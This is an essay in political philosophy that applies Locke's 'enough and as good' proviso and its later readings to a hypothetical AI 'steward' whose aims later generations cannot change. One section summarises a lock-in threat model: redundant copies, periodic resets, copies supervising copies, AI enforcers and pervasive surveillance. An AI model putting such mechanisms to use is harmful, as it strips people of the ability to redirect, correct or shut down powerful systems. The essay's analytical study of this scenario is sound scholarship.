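# The Lockean proviso between generations and control over AI systems

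## Locke's condition on taking from the common, and what control over AI means

The Lockean proviso is a condition on how people may come to own things that were once open to everyone. The English philosopher John Locke (1690) argued in *Of Property*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise* on government, that a person who works on some part of nature makes it his own, "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". The American philosopher Robert Nozick named the condition in 1974 and read it as a ban on making other people worse off. Philosophers still disagree about what "enough, and as good" means and who counts as "others".

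Locke's "others" may include people who live later. Writers who count them usually have worn-out land or extinct species in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises an odder version of the problem. People might build an AI system that runs for centuries on an aim they chose for it, leaving their descendants richer than anyone before them but unable to change what the system does. Whether the builders have left enough and as good depends on what people take from the common and what control over an AI system consists of.

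### From a common world to private property

Locke begins with a puzzle. Reason and scripture both persuaded him that the earth belongs to mankind in common, and it is then unclear how any one person could own so much as an apple. He could have answered that everybody else consents. He refuses that answer, because anyone who waited for the agreement of all mankind before eating would starve in the middle of plenty (§28). So he needs a way for one person, acting alone, to turn a common thing into a private one. His argument in §27 has four steps:

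1. Every person owns himself.
2. He therefore owns his labour.
3. When he takes a thing out of the state in which nature left it, he mixes his labour with it, and so joins to it something that is already his.
4. Nobody else has a right to what he has joined to the thing, so nobody else has a right to the thing, at least where enough and as good remains in common.

On this account, a gatherer owns his acorns as soon as he picks them up, before he boils or eats them. Likewise, a man owns as much land as he can till and use the product of (§32). Locke adds a separate limit to prevent waste. A person may take only what he can use before it spoils, and anything beyond that belongs to others (§31).

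The third step has bothered commentators since Hume. In the standard counterexample, which Shrader-Frechette (1993) repeats in *Locke and Limits on Land Ownership*, someone pours a can of tomato juice into the sea. He surely loses the juice without coming to own the sea. She finds four reasons in Locke for thinking that labour still gives title. First, people must take things to survive. Second, private taking is efficient. Locke estimates that an enclosed and cultivated acre yields ten times as much as the same acre lying waste, and then says this figure is low (§37). Third, the industrious deserve what they make. Fourth, labour accounts for nearly all the value of useful things, in most cases ninety-nine parts in a hundred (§40).

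Need and efficiency are good reasons to let people take what they can use. It is harder to see how need, at least, could justify letting them decide permanently how those things are used, even after they die.

### What an owner has

Appropriation means making something unowned one's own, so that others may use it only with one's permission. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, break full ownership of an object into five kinds of right, all of them moral rather than legal:

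- control: the freedom to use the object, and a claim that others not use it;
- transfer: the power to sell, rent, lend or give away any of these rights;
- compensation from anyone who uses the object without permission;
- enforcement: the right to use force to prevent violations or to collect what violators owe;
- immunity against losing any of these rights without consent.

Left-libertarians and right-libertarians agree that people fully own themselves. Right-libertarians hold that natural resources start out unowned and that anyone may take them as private property, with few limits. Left-libertarians hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way, so anyone who takes more than a fair share owes compensation to the others.

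Some on the right drop the proviso altogether. Steiner and Vallentyne find that implausible, since it would allow one person to destroy the world before anybody else had appropriated any of it. They also think the usual proviso is too narrow because it governs only appropriation. It would not restrict someone in a crowded country who claims no property but wrecks forests and rivers on a huge scale. They therefore apply the proviso to use as well, and credit the philosopher Eric Mack with seeing the need for this. In one of Mack's cases, a ring of people surrounds a woman without touching her. They claim no land, but she cannot leave without pushing past their bodies, which they own.

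The wider version is more relevant to AI, because a group can decide what a system does without claiming to own it.

### Why the condition looked easy to meet

Locke thought his condition was easy to meet. He says nobody could feel injured by another man's drinking, even a long drink, if a whole river of the same water was left (§33). He holds that the same is true of land where there is enough of it, because one man can work only a small part of the earth and consume only a small part of its produce, so his neighbour still has room for as good a plot as before. He claims that even in the 1690s the world had enough land for twice its inhabitants, and that a family settling in the "vacant places of America" would give nobody cause to complain (§36). The example assumes those places were vacant, but, as Shrader-Frechette notes, historians now more readily recognise that many settlers stole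 land from the people who lived there.

The river comparison fails in some cases from the same chapter. When a villager fences off part of an English common, the remainder is not as good for the other commoners as the whole was when they could all use it (§35). Locke objects to that enclosure mainly because it breaks the law of the land, but his observation about the remainder doesn't depend on the law. He also grants that population and money had made land scarce in some parts of the world (§45). Because gold does not rot, a man can sell his surplus for it and hold far more land than his family could use without wasting anything. Locke thinks people accepted the resulting inequality when they tacitly agreed to use money (§50). People not yet born have had no chance to refuse that agreement.

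Later generations make the condition harder to meet. Suppose an island has 100 plots, and each generation fences ten and passes them to its own heirs. The eleventh generation of newcomers finds no land left, and doubling the island to 200 plots only delays this until the twenty-first. "Land enough for double the inhabitants" provides for the people alive at one time, but the number of people across generations has no fixed limit. The condition stays easy to meet only if each generation gives back what it took or leaves something else that counts as equally good.

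The Constitutional Law Foundation's *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution, The Stewardship Doctrine* concedes that Locke probably had his contemporaries in mind. It argues for extending his condition to later generations because the world's population has doubled many times since he wrote and because he cared about the preservation of the whole species. Locke's text gives this some support, since in §25 he supposes that the world was given to Adam "and his posterity in common", which would make people who come later commoners like everyone else.

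Scholars also dispute whether the condition still binds anyone. In §27 it reads as a condition on title, though the phrase "at least where" strictly secures title only where enough remains and leaves open whether title holds where too little does. In §33 it reads as a report that enough did remain. Some scholars conclude that Locke was only describing the early days. Shrader-Frechette replies that the proviso holds for all time, because Locke calls the law of nature an eternal rule that limits legislators and property owners alike, and he never withdraws the right to subsistence when money arrives. After that point, she reads "enough, and as good" as "not being made worse off". This makes a good case that some limit on property persists, but it is weaker evidence that the limit is this clause, and she allows that the historical Locke might not have accepted the restrictions she draws from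 his words. The dispute matters little for the problem of AI, because most present-day defenders of the proviso defend it as a principle and not as a reading of Locke.

### Benefits, access and the capacity to redirect

A person who lives among AI systems that others built may have any of three things, and having one does not guarantee having the others.

*Benefits* are whatever the system produces that reaches her, such as cheap medicine or a monthly payment from the firms it runs. *Access* is the permission and the means to use the system herself. The *capacity to redirect* is the actual, not merely formal, ability to change the system's goals, or to stop or replace it.

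Controlling an AI system is different from using it or benefiting from it. A pensioner can live off a fund that an AI system manages without ever using the system. A subscriber can use a system all day without being able to change any of its rules. An inspector who can shut a system down might neither use it nor benefit from it.

Control over an AI system here means being able in fact to redirect it, which owning it does not guarantee. If a machine restores its old settings whenever anyone edits them, heirs could hold every ownership right over it that Steiner and Vallentyne list and still be unable to redirect it. Ownership determines who may do what with the machine, but the ability to redirect it also depends on how the engineers built it. This ability comes in degrees. Each voter has a share of it when a majority vote can change a system's aim, but nobody has much of it when the change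 needs the signature of every person alive.

Locke never had to separate the benefits of land from its use and control. A man who finds as good a plot next to his neighbour's gets the harvest, the use of the soil and the choice of what to plant. People want only water from a river. The two examples, which Locke calls "perfectly the same", therefore differ in whether they involve control, and "as good" could refer to the water or to the whole position of a farmer on his own land.

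### How an aim could outlast the people who chose it

Control over land eventually passes to later people because landowners die and empires fall apart. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that the power to redirect AI systems need not pass on in this way. They claim that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

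Someone who wants this has to preserve the aim, keep the institution acting on it, and stop outsiders from interfering.

A digital mind would be comparatively easy to preserve. Writing keeps only a little of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology, but a stored digital mind could answer. Copying errors are manageable because a machine can keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy of a digit goes wrong independently one time in a hundred, a majority of three copies goes wrong about three times in ten thousand, and a majority of five about once in a hundred thousand. Errors from an earthquake or a fire are not independent, so the copies have to be kept in many places. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could erase them all.

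Acting on the aim is harder. A human institution depends on officials who have their own desires and eventually die. AI systems could take over every task the institution needs to survive, but they must keep learning about the world, and learning may change their aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an untouched copy of the original system to judge hard cases, resetting working systems often, and having less-changed copies supervise more experienced ones. An institution that feared change enough could even halt philosophical inquiry or all technological progress.

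Past regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years, ended through invasion, the death of leaders, new technology or revolt. An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance would not be invaded, and its soldiers and clerks would not mutiny if they were AI systems with the right aims. It could assign a human-level AI system to watch every person if it had to, though Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

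Each stage depends on assumptions. AGI has to exist, and most of the world's economic and military power has to back the institution at the start. Somebody also has to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which nobody had done when Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote. Solving an easier version than the usual one would be enough, because human-level systems suffice and a dominant institution could take its time. Finnveden and his co-authors call the parts about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and the parts about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They are most confident that the institution could last millions of years on Earth, where it could let everything stagnate. They think it more likely than not that it could last trillions of years, setting aside alien civilisations. These claims concern what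 people could do, and they leave open the possibility that almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change.

The proviso requires a much weaker claim than the one Finnveden and colleagues make. A system that outlasts its makers by fifty years has already withheld something from the next generation, and Finnveden and colleagues think an actor might well secure a few decades of stability first and then extend it. The doubtful assumption is that one system will dominate. If several AI systems compete and people can switch between them, later generations can still change course by replacing a system, however hard each one is to change.

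They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out. They avoid the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, a state in which key features are almost impossible to change, because it is often difficult to specify whose ability to make changes should count. They admit a drawback of their own definition, which is that it covers a thoughtful society that has made up its mind and remains free to change it. That freedom is what matters most for the question of what later people inherit, so in what follows lock-in means that a system's aims, or a group's control, will persist for a very long time whatever later people want.

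A system can last and still let people redirect it. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution could be able to withstand any revolution and still let the population change it by voting. Builders who could make an aim permanent could also make it changeable only by vote. So if later generations cannot change the system, someone either chose that or failed to prevent it.

### The steward case

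Suppose one generation, the founders, inherits a living standard indexed at 100. They build an AI system, the steward, to run farms, power stations, hospitals and investment. They give it the fixed aim of raising living standards as far as it can within the laws of the founders' day, and they protect that aim by the methods just described. Their successors enjoy a living standard of 300 and may use the steward as freely as the founders did, but they cannot change its aim, switch it off or replace it.

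The numbers and the rest of the set-up are illustrative. The steward works as its makers intended, though real systems break, and its aim is not cruel. The founders are all dead when the successors arrive, and no living person holds a hidden key. Real generations overlap, but this set-up follows the simplified core case of Steiner and Vallentyne, in which they do not.

Suppose nine in ten successors come to want something the founders' laws do not allow for, such as slower growth and more wild country. They can argue, vote and march, but the steward goes on as before. In Locke's terms, their river is three times as wide as the founders' was, but they are like farmers who can never choose what to grow because someone has already decided it for every field.

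No published work seems to apply the proviso to a case like this one. Locke wrote about acorns, deer and land. Steiner and Vallentyne extend the proviso to later generations, but they discuss natural and other resources, not machines with aims of their own. Finnveden and colleagues discuss whether lasting institutions are feasible, and briefly whether they would be good, but not what the builders owe anyone under a theory of property. The steward case, any verdict the proviso yields on the steward, and the split between benefits, access and the capacity to redirect therefore apply older arguments to a new case, and any mistakes in them are not those of the writers cited here.

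Others have applied Locke to related questions about AI. The unsigned You On AI Field Guide's *Locke's Proviso* applies the condition to the data on which companies train AI systems, and Bozenhard (2026) examines the accusation that such training is theft. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, uses the *Second Treatise* to comment more generally on recent AI technology. Extending Locke to new subjects has misled people before. Lawyers and judges have used his labour theory to defend creators' rights so often that, as the legal scholar Wendy Gordon points out, some now credit him with an explicit defence of intellectual property, which he never wrote.

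## Leaving later people no worse off

Right-libertarians who accept a proviso usually take it to mean that an appropriation must leave nobody worse off. Nozick (1974) gives the best-known version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He observes that when someone appropriates a thing, everybody else loses the liberty to use it, but that this loss need not harm them. If someone appropriates a grain of sand from Coney Island, other people can no longer do as they please with that grain, but they have plenty of others.

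When supplies are smaller, a latecomer may lose the chance to improve his position by appropriating something himself, and he may also lose the free use of things he could previously use without owning them. Suppose farmers fence every good plot in a valley but leave a wide common. A newcomer can no longer appropriate a good plot, but he can still graze his cow on the common. If the farmers fence the common too, he loses both.

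Nozick distinguishes a stringent proviso from a weaker one. The stringent proviso rules out the loss of free use, and also the loss of the chance to appropriate unless some other benefit makes up for it. The weaker proviso rules out only the loss of free use.

### Why Nozick chose the weaker proviso

Once the land runs out, the stringent proviso implies that every earlier appropriation was illegitimate. On the island of 100 plots, the eleventh generation finds nothing left, so the tenth broke the proviso by taking the last plots. The ninth therefore left the tenth no plots it could legitimately take, and so broke the proviso as well. The same reasoning applies back to the first generation, which fenced ten plots while ninety were still unclaimed. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean 'Enough-and-as-Good' Proviso*, accepts this argument and concludes that once a chain of appropriations ends in scarcity,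 labour under the stringent proviso cannot give anyone in the chain a permanent title.

Counting later people makes scarcity almost certain. Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, reports a point by the philosopher John Sanders: if everyone must leave enough and as good for future generations too, nobody may take more than a tiny amount, if anything. The difficulty is worst for land, the kind of property Locke cared about most, because nature limits its supply.

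Nozick blocks the regress by adopting the weaker proviso. The eleventh generation cannot appropriate a plot, but the tenth did nothing wrong as long as it left the eleventh something to use, so there is no violation to trace back. He admits that crowding might hurt the remaining users long before the last plot is taken. Other Lockeans avoid the regress in other ways. According to Varden, A. John Simmons would have owners give newcomers subsistence and some conveniences instead of land, while Gopal Sreenivasan and Michael Otsuka would redistribute the land itself.

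The weaker proviso strongly favors the founders in the steward case. It protects free use, and their successors may use the steward as freely as the founders did. The successors lose the chance to take charge of the steward or of anything that could replace it, but the weaker proviso does not count that loss. Even under the stringent proviso, the founders could argue that a living standard of 300 compensates for the loss.

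### A baseline before property

Nobody can judge whether a person is worse off without a baseline, the situation with which to compare hers. Nozick compares life under a system of permanent private property with life without one, and he asks whether people who arrive too late to appropriate anything do worse under the first. He thinks they don't, for reasons that defenders of property often give:

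- Private property puts resources in the hands of people who can use them most productively.
- Someone with a new idea can try it without persuading one particular person or small group.
- People can choose which risks to bear.
- Some owners hold resources back to sell in future markets, which protects later people.
- Unpopular people can look for work with a different employer.

He offers these as evidence that property satisfies the proviso, not as a utilitarian justification of property.

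He also says that fixing the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it, but he is sure that it is very low compared with what a society with private property produces. We can set it at 5 on the index used for the steward case. Only a catastrophe, or something like a desert island, would push people below that. A man may not appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, nor may he do so if he owns one and all the others dry up through no fault of his. The owner of the only island in an area may not turn away a shipwrecked castaway as a trespasser. An appropriator who would otherwise break the proviso can go ahead if he compensates the people he harms.

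These limits still apply when a thing is later sold or bequeathed. If nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may buy it all either. Nozick calls this the "historical shadow" of the proviso. The proviso would cover a group that gained control of the world's AI systems through a series of lawful purchases, but it would limit the group only if other people fell below the baseline.

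The steward's defenders can use this low baseline, but some of the reasons for expecting people to stay above it don't apply to their case. Two of the five advantages depend on there being many owners, and here one system runs the successors' farms, hospitals and investment, so a successor with a new idea for any of them has no rival owner to go to. Nozick also believes that a free market will not in fact break the proviso, but he contrasts ordinary businesses with protective agencies, which can become monopolies because they use force. The dominant institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe is more like a protective agency than an ordinary business. The successors in the steward case are above the baseline because the example gives them 300, not because competition protects them.

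In an exchange published by Liberty Fund (2013), the libertarian Jan Narveson endorses fellow libertarian Eric Mack's account of the proviso. On this account, a person may not acquire something if that leaves others worse off than they would be in a state of nature without property, but he does not have to leave them as good a portion as he took.

### Did Locke mean it as a condition?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that Locke did not intend leaving "enough and as good" for others to be a condition of ownership. Layman finds the argument compelling and sets it out in three steps.

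The first is grammatical. "At least where" does not rule out title where too little remains, just as a shop that opens at least on weekdays may also open on Sundays.

Waldron then notes that, a few paragraphs later, Locke imagines someone objecting that his theory would let a man take as much as he liked, and answers with the limit on spoilage. It would be odd for Locke to treat the question as new if he had already settled it with a different limit.

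Finally, a strict condition would conflict with Locke's account of natural law. Locke holds that a person must preserve herself first and must help preserve others only when her own survival is not at stake. In a famine, a duty to leave enough for everybody else could require her to starve. Someone might answer that Locke meant the condition to apply only in times of plenty, but then Sanders's point about future generations applies, since no plenty is large enough for all of them. On Waldron's reading, desperate people still have a right of charity, which lets them use other people's property to survive.

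Most scholars have not accepted this. They reply that Locke says nobody had reason to complain while land was abundant, and that he connects scarcity with "prejudice" and "injury". Simmons infers that Locke leaves room to question large holdings once land is scarce. Locke also believes that God gave the world to everyone in common, and it is hard to see why he would mention that enough was left if this made no moral difference.

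The replies show that scarcity troubled Locke, but not that he thought it cancelled anyone's title. Layman takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that large holdings can be morally objectionable even if they violate nobody's rights, because they leave many people better fed but subject to the arbitrary power of others. Locke held that the subjects of an absolute monarch are unfree even if the monarch treats them kindly. If Layman is right, the steward's successors may have a complaint that Locke would recognise, but not one under the proviso. Layman finds a remedy in Locke, a duty to join in setting up a government, but it would do little for the successors because their government could not change the steward either.

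### Three baselines between generations

Nozick's baseline is a world without private property. Between generations, the baseline can instead be a world without some or all of the people who came before. Gosseries (2008) works through three such baselines in *Theories of intergenerational justice*. In his account, each generation hands the next a basket of capital in the broadest sense, including technology, institutions, the environment and culture as well as machines and buildings. A generation saves if it hands on a bigger basket than it inherited, and dissaves if it hands on a smaller one.

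The first-generation baseline requires each generation to leave the next at least the equivalent of what the first, prehistoric generation appropriated for itself. A rich generation could therefore use up most of what it inherited. If the first generation appropriated 5 and the founders inherited 100, the founders could use up 95 and still comply.

This baseline is too strict in one respect, though. Gosseries imagines a minor ice age that began in the previous generation's time and will last for two more generations, making land less productive and killing off species. If the world was worth 5 to the first people but the ice age alone would reduce that to 4, the present generation would have to make up a loss that nobody caused. Gosseries sees no reason for a Lockean to require that. The proviso concerns what one person's existence takes away from another, so the right comparison is with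 how things would stand without the people whose duty is in question.

Under the **no-predecessors baseline**, each generation must leave the next at least what the next could have appropriated if no earlier generation had existed. Gosseries prefers a refinement he takes from Peter Vallentyne, which sets the baseline at what the next generation would have inherited if no earlier generation had caused a net improvement or deterioration. With this refinement, the ice age lowers the baseline to 4, and nobody has to compensate for it.

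But this baseline handles human damage badly. Suppose earlier generations overgrazed the land without inventing anything to make up for it, and handed on 3 where nature alone would have left 4. The present generation must then save 1 to repair damage for which it is no more responsible than its children are. If earlier generations were instead productive and handed on 100, the present generation may squander 96.

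Under the inheritance baseline, each generation must leave the next at least what the next would have inherited if the present generation had caused no net improvement or deterioration. The baseline includes everything earlier people built and excludes whatever earlier people or nature destroyed. A generation may leave more than it inherited but doesn't have to. It may leave less only where the loss has nothing to do with its own activity. If the climate worsened only because of emissions by people now dead, the living would have no specific duty under this baseline to repair the damage. Gosseries notes that an egalitarian would disagree.

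He compares rules like these to the notices in mountain huts. The inheritance baseline resembles a notice that hikers must leave the hut as clean as they found it but needn't rebuild the porch if a storm carries it off during their stay. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it is less convincing as an account of "enough", because old damage and storm damage can accumulate for centuries even if every generation follows the rule.

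### The steward on each baseline

In the founders' case, the first generation had 5, nature alone would have left 4, and the founders inherited 100. The steward adds 200, so the successors enjoy 300. That is 295 above the first-generation baseline, 296 above the no-predecessors baseline and 200 above the inheritance baseline.

In a variant, the steward reaches its targets partly by exhausting soils, fisheries and forests that the founders inherited. Suppose this destroys 80 of the original 100. If the steward still adds 200, the successors have 220. If it adds only 50, they have 70.

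| Baseline | Minimum for the successors | Nothing destroyed, 200 added: 300 | 80 destroyed, 200 added: 220 | 80 destroyed, 50 added: 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 5 | passes | passes | passes |
| No predecessors | 4 | passes | passes | passes |
| Inheritance | 100 | passes | passes | fails by 30 |

With a destructive steward, the founders violate the proviso only under the inheritance baseline, and only when the steward produces too little to make up for the damage. In the middle case the steward destroys four-fifths of what the founders received, but they still comply because Gosseries counts net changes. In the last case the founders would owe their successors a further 30 in some other form.

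Delayed damage is harder to catch. Suppose the soils fail a generation later and the founders' grandchildren have 60. The successors left them worse off than anyone had been since before the founders, but the successors neither caused the loss nor could have stopped it, so they are not at fault under the inheritance baseline. The founders left the next generation 220, so if living standards are the measure and each generation answers only to the next, nobody has broken the rule. Measuring the basket itself would help, since a farm with dying soil is worth less than its latest harvest suggests, but the founders would have to know that the soil was dying.

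The successors' inability to change the steward does not affect any result in the table. The founders comply whenever the successors' living standard, *w*, is at least as great as the baseline, *b*, so a steward that nobody can change and one that a majority can change by voting get the same verdict if both produce 300. The comparison can even favour lock-in. If the founders built a changeable steward and spent so much on keeping it under public control that their successors had 95, they would fail the inheritance baseline, while founders who allowed no changes and delivered 300 would pass it.

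A defender of the baselines could fairly say that frustration makes people worse off. Nine in ten successors want slower growth and more wild country, so perhaps 300 overstates how well they live. But the adjustment would have to be very large to change the result, since cutting their living standard by a third would still leave them at 200, twice the highest baseline. Lock-in could also make people poorer, because nobody could correct a steward that began to fail. If living standards then sank to 60 and stayed there, the comparison would reflect the fall, but only because people were poorer, not because they lacked control.

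Gosseries's basket contains institutions, so it could also contain the capacity to redirect an AI system. But he deliberately compares the size of baskets, not their contents, which he says need a separate debate. To count this capacity toward a basket's size, someone would have to decide how much wealth it is worth.

### One owner of everything

Critics of Nozick noticed the same gap in the case of land. Otsuka, who credits the objection to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, takes Nozick to hold that a person may acquire unowned land if and only if this makes nobody else worse off than in a state of nature where no land is privately held. Suppose ten people live hand to mouth by hunting and gathering at a level of 5. One of them claims all the land, hires the other nine and pays them 5 each, or perhaps 6. Nobody is worse off, so her claim is legitimate under this condition. She keeps everything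 the land yields above their wages, and the others can work on her terms or go without.

David Gordon defends right-libertarianism in *Is Inequality Indefensible?* (*Mises Review*, 2003), a review of *Libertarianism Without Inequality*, the book in which Otsuka argues this. Gordon argues that Otsuka has mistaken one part of the theory for the whole. In his view, the proviso only restricts a principle under which people acquire land by working on it. Nobody can come to own a continent by announcing that she does, and no one could work enough land for the example to arise in practice. He adds that even if the objection succeeded, it would only be a reason to adjust the proviso, not to replace it with equal shares.

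Gordon's second reply is right that a bad result in one case doesn't establish equality as the remedy. His first reply has two weaknesses. Nozick himself doubts that labour can mark out what a person owns. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and his defence of the proviso doesn't depend on Locke's theory of labour. The reply also covers only the first taking of land, but someone could end up with all the land by buying or inheriting it.

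AI weakens the labour limit further. Locke counted the turf his servant cut as his own (§28). If the work of a person's machines also counts as hers, her strength and lifespan no longer limit how much land she can work, and the founders' steward could farm all the land.

Some right-libertarians defend appropriation on broader grounds, arguing that a pasture or fishery open to everybody is soon ruined, so people who take resources out of the commons do more to leave enough for others than people who leave them there. Open resources do tend to be ruined, and this gives later people a reason to want someone in charge of the fishery, but no reason to want the manager's instructions fixed permanently.

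The Cohen and Otsuka objection combines two complaints, low wages and subjection to the owner. The steward case separates them, because its successors have 300 rather than 5. If low wages were the only problem, the founders would have done nothing wrong, but Gordon's own argument against Otsuka suggests that subjection matters too. Otsuka would give the poor and disabled so much property that everyone else would have to work for them to get more than a bare living. Gordon replies that a person with a legal monopoly of everything beyond subsistence would be close to "absolute command", and that the society would hardly be free. He is attacking equal shares, but his remark applies just as well to a single owner who satisfies Nozick's proviso.

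### Worse off in what respect?

The founders pass so easily because the comparison uses living standards. *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough* (Spafford, 2023) summarises Daniel Attas's argument that anyone who proposes a no-worse-off rule must settle five matters: in what respect people must be no worse off, whether the rule covers only owning or also the act of taking, which people count, what the baseline is, and how long people must remain no worse off. Including future people also raises the non-identity problem, because the choices that affect them may determine who they are.

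Attas thinks that right-libertarians have no good way to settle these questions. The lenient answers are implausible or clash with their other beliefs, and the strict answers mean that hardly anyone has ever managed to appropriate anything. The answer based on living standards clashes because libertarians generally deny that other people's welfare creates duties, and a duty to keep others as well off as before would amount to a duty to improve whatever one owns.

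The philosopher Bas van der Vossen therefore proposes a different measure. A person is *subjected* with respect to a right to the extent that her ability to exercise it depends on other people's choices. If a cartel owns all the land, newcomers can acquire property only if the cartel agrees, and he thinks this dependence wrongs them even if the cartel pays well. His proviso allows an appropriation only if it leaves others no more subjected than they would be without appropriation. He thinks people can satisfy it even when no unowned land is left, as long as many employers compete for workers, because a newcomer rejected by one employer can go to another.

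Spafford argues that competition between employers is not enough to satisfy the proviso. Suppose X and Y have taken all the land and Z arrives. If neither will hire Z, she cannot acquire property. If only Y will, she depends on Y. If both will, she depends on neither, and the proviso seems to hold. But if X refused to hire Z, she would depend on Y, and Y's appropriation would break the proviso. Y's power to appropriate therefore depends on X's choice, which means that X has subjected Y. Adding a fourth person, W, with land and jobs to offer protects Y but makes X's power to appropriate depend on W, and the problem recurs however many employers there are. Spafford concludes that a few people can never take everything under this proviso, and that it holds only if latecomers get an equal share of natural resources to appropriate.

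The argument assumes that being at the mercy of one employer among millions counts as subjection. Van der Vossen at one point suggests that only substantial dependence matters. Spafford replies that whether a dependence is substantial would then vary with how one describes the right. Eating one acorn, for example, barely affects a right to eat acorns in general but abolishes a right to eat that particular acorn.

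In the steward case that dispute hardly matters, because there is no competition. The successors have one system, as the newcomers have one cartel, and what they can do with their farms and hospitals depends on a choice the founders made. Their living standards are three times as high as the founders' were, but in terms of subjection they are probably worse off than if the steward had never existed. But Van der Vossen is concerned with the right to acquire property, and the successors might still own houses, shares and even the fields the steward farms.

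## Leaving later people a decent share or an equal opportunity

Nozick's proviso compares a person's life with a baseline, while other Lockeans look at what she has to start with. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that people who use or take unowned things must leave others a valuable enough *initial opportunity* to use resources. This opportunity is what a person could do with the resources over her whole life, from when she arrives. She is responsible for how she uses it, so if two people start with equally good farms and one neglects his, he has no claim on the other.

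### A decent share and an equal one

They state a weak proviso and a strong one. Under the *Decent Share Proviso*, a person may use or appropriate an unowned resource if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Doing so gives her no more than a decent lifetime opportunity to use natural resources.
2. Doing so disadvantages nobody else whose own lifetime opportunity falls short of decent.

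Under the *Egalitarian Proviso*, she may do so if and only if it disadvantages nobody who ends up with less than an equally valuable lifetime opportunity.

"May" has two senses here. If someone may use a resource, nobody has a right over it that requires her to leave it alone. If she may appropriate it, her attempt to become its owner succeeds. Neither sense lets her do whatever she likes with the resource, just as owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to drive it into a pedestrian.

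A decent opportunity is one that allows a minimally adequate life, for example by covering basic needs. The first condition of the weak proviso protects people in hard times by letting someone with barely enough take what she needs, even if her neighbour then falls short.

Steiner and Vallentyne accept that people must leave at least a decent share, provided the threshold is low, such as enough for a life worth living, but they deny that this is sufficient. Suppose natural resources could give everyone a wonderful life, but one person destroys most of them and leaves each of the others only enough for a decent life. She satisfies this weak proviso, but she has clearly used more than her fair share. Because no human being made the natural world, Steiner and Vallentyne find it plausible that everyone has some kind of equal claim to use it.

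Under the strong proviso, a taking is wrong only if it contributes to leaving someone with less than an equal opportunity, so there is no duty to enrich later generations. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that early generations must save until their society can support just institutions. Steiner and Vallentyne reject this because it requires poorer people to make sacrifices for richer ones.

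In the steward case, we can use living standards as a proxy for the value of opportunities and set the decent level at 20. The founders had 100 and their successors have 300, so the founders satisfy both provisos. In the variant where the steward ruins the soil and leaves the successors 70, the founders satisfy the weak proviso but break the strong one.

### Property that harms later people

In *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations*, the philosopher Clark Wolf (1996) bases his version of the Lockean proviso on harm to later people rather than on their shares. Whether present property rights are valid depends partly on how private property is likely to affect later people, whose interests can sometimes override an owner's claims. His minimal premise is that the living act wrongly if they unnecessarily deprive future people of the productive means to meet their basic needs.

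Wolf connects this with John Stuart Mill's principle that the law may limit liberty only to prevent harm to others. In *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law*, he argues that people who accept Mill's principle should not treat future harms differently from present ones in this respect. He borrows a case from Toby Page in which a project will triple national income every year until 2180, at almost no cost, and then the sun will explode. Everyone who votes on the project gains from it, but Wolf thinks they are still obliged to reject it.

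Nozick hoped that some owners would hold resources back to sell in future markets. In reply, Wolf imagines two people, Adam and Eve, who own fields that yield manna and forests that yield wood. Adam has too much wood and Eve too much manna, so each year they trade until neither can gain except at the other's expense. They can work the land sustainably, or work it harder and enjoy ninety years of plenty before output falls towards zero. Their yearly trades can be efficient on either path. If they don't expect to live to see the collapse, they may rationally choose the ninety years. Loving their children may not change this, since their children and grandchildren will enjoy the plenty too.

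A steward built to maximise living standards could make the same choice on a larger scale. Wolf's premise covers damage that appears many generations later, which a rule that makes each generation responsible only to the next can miss. But the premise covers only damage bad enough to leave people without the means to meet their needs, so successors who have a living standard of 300 under a steward that keeps working have no complaint under it.

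Perhaps losing control over the steward is a harm of another kind. Wolf imagines that before Beth is born, Alph arranges for money that will be due to her to go to his own children. Alph dies and his children innocently spend the money, but Wolf thinks Alph has still violated rights that Beth came to have. The example is persuasive because Beth was entitled to the money. Whether the founders took something from their successors in the same way depends on whether the successors were entitled to a say over the steward, and we can't settle that with an account of harm unless we also have an account of what people are due.

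### Where decency begins

The weak proviso needs a line between a decent share and a less than decent one. Steiner and Vallentyne cite the philosopher Richard Arneson's doubts that anyone can draw this line without being arbitrary. An index of living standards has no significant threshold between 19 and 21, so it is hard to see why a generation that leaves later people at 21 is blameless and one that leaves them at 19 is not.

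Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, agrees that thresholds look arbitrary on a scale of welfare or wealth, because benefits there have no natural stopping point. She replies that needs do have one. Once a starving man has eaten enough, more food does him no further nutritional good. She follows the philosopher David Wiggins in treating needs as what a person must have to avoid harm, so the threshold falls where a particular harm ends.

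This works well for food and shelter. The line is less clear for education or security, but a vague line is a smaller problem than an arbitrary one. However, the reply keeps the threshold low, which leaves it open to the objection about the person who lays waste to a bountiful world.

Casal calls one common reading of Locke's condition *Conservative Sufficiency*. It lets people transform nature as they please if everyone, now and later, has enough, and it requires no further sharing. Its defenders say that equality matters less between distant generations than between neighbours, because inequality lets some neighbours dominate or exploit others, which the dead are less able to do to the living. The steward weakens this defence, because the founders' decisions still determine how every farm and hospital is run after their deaths.

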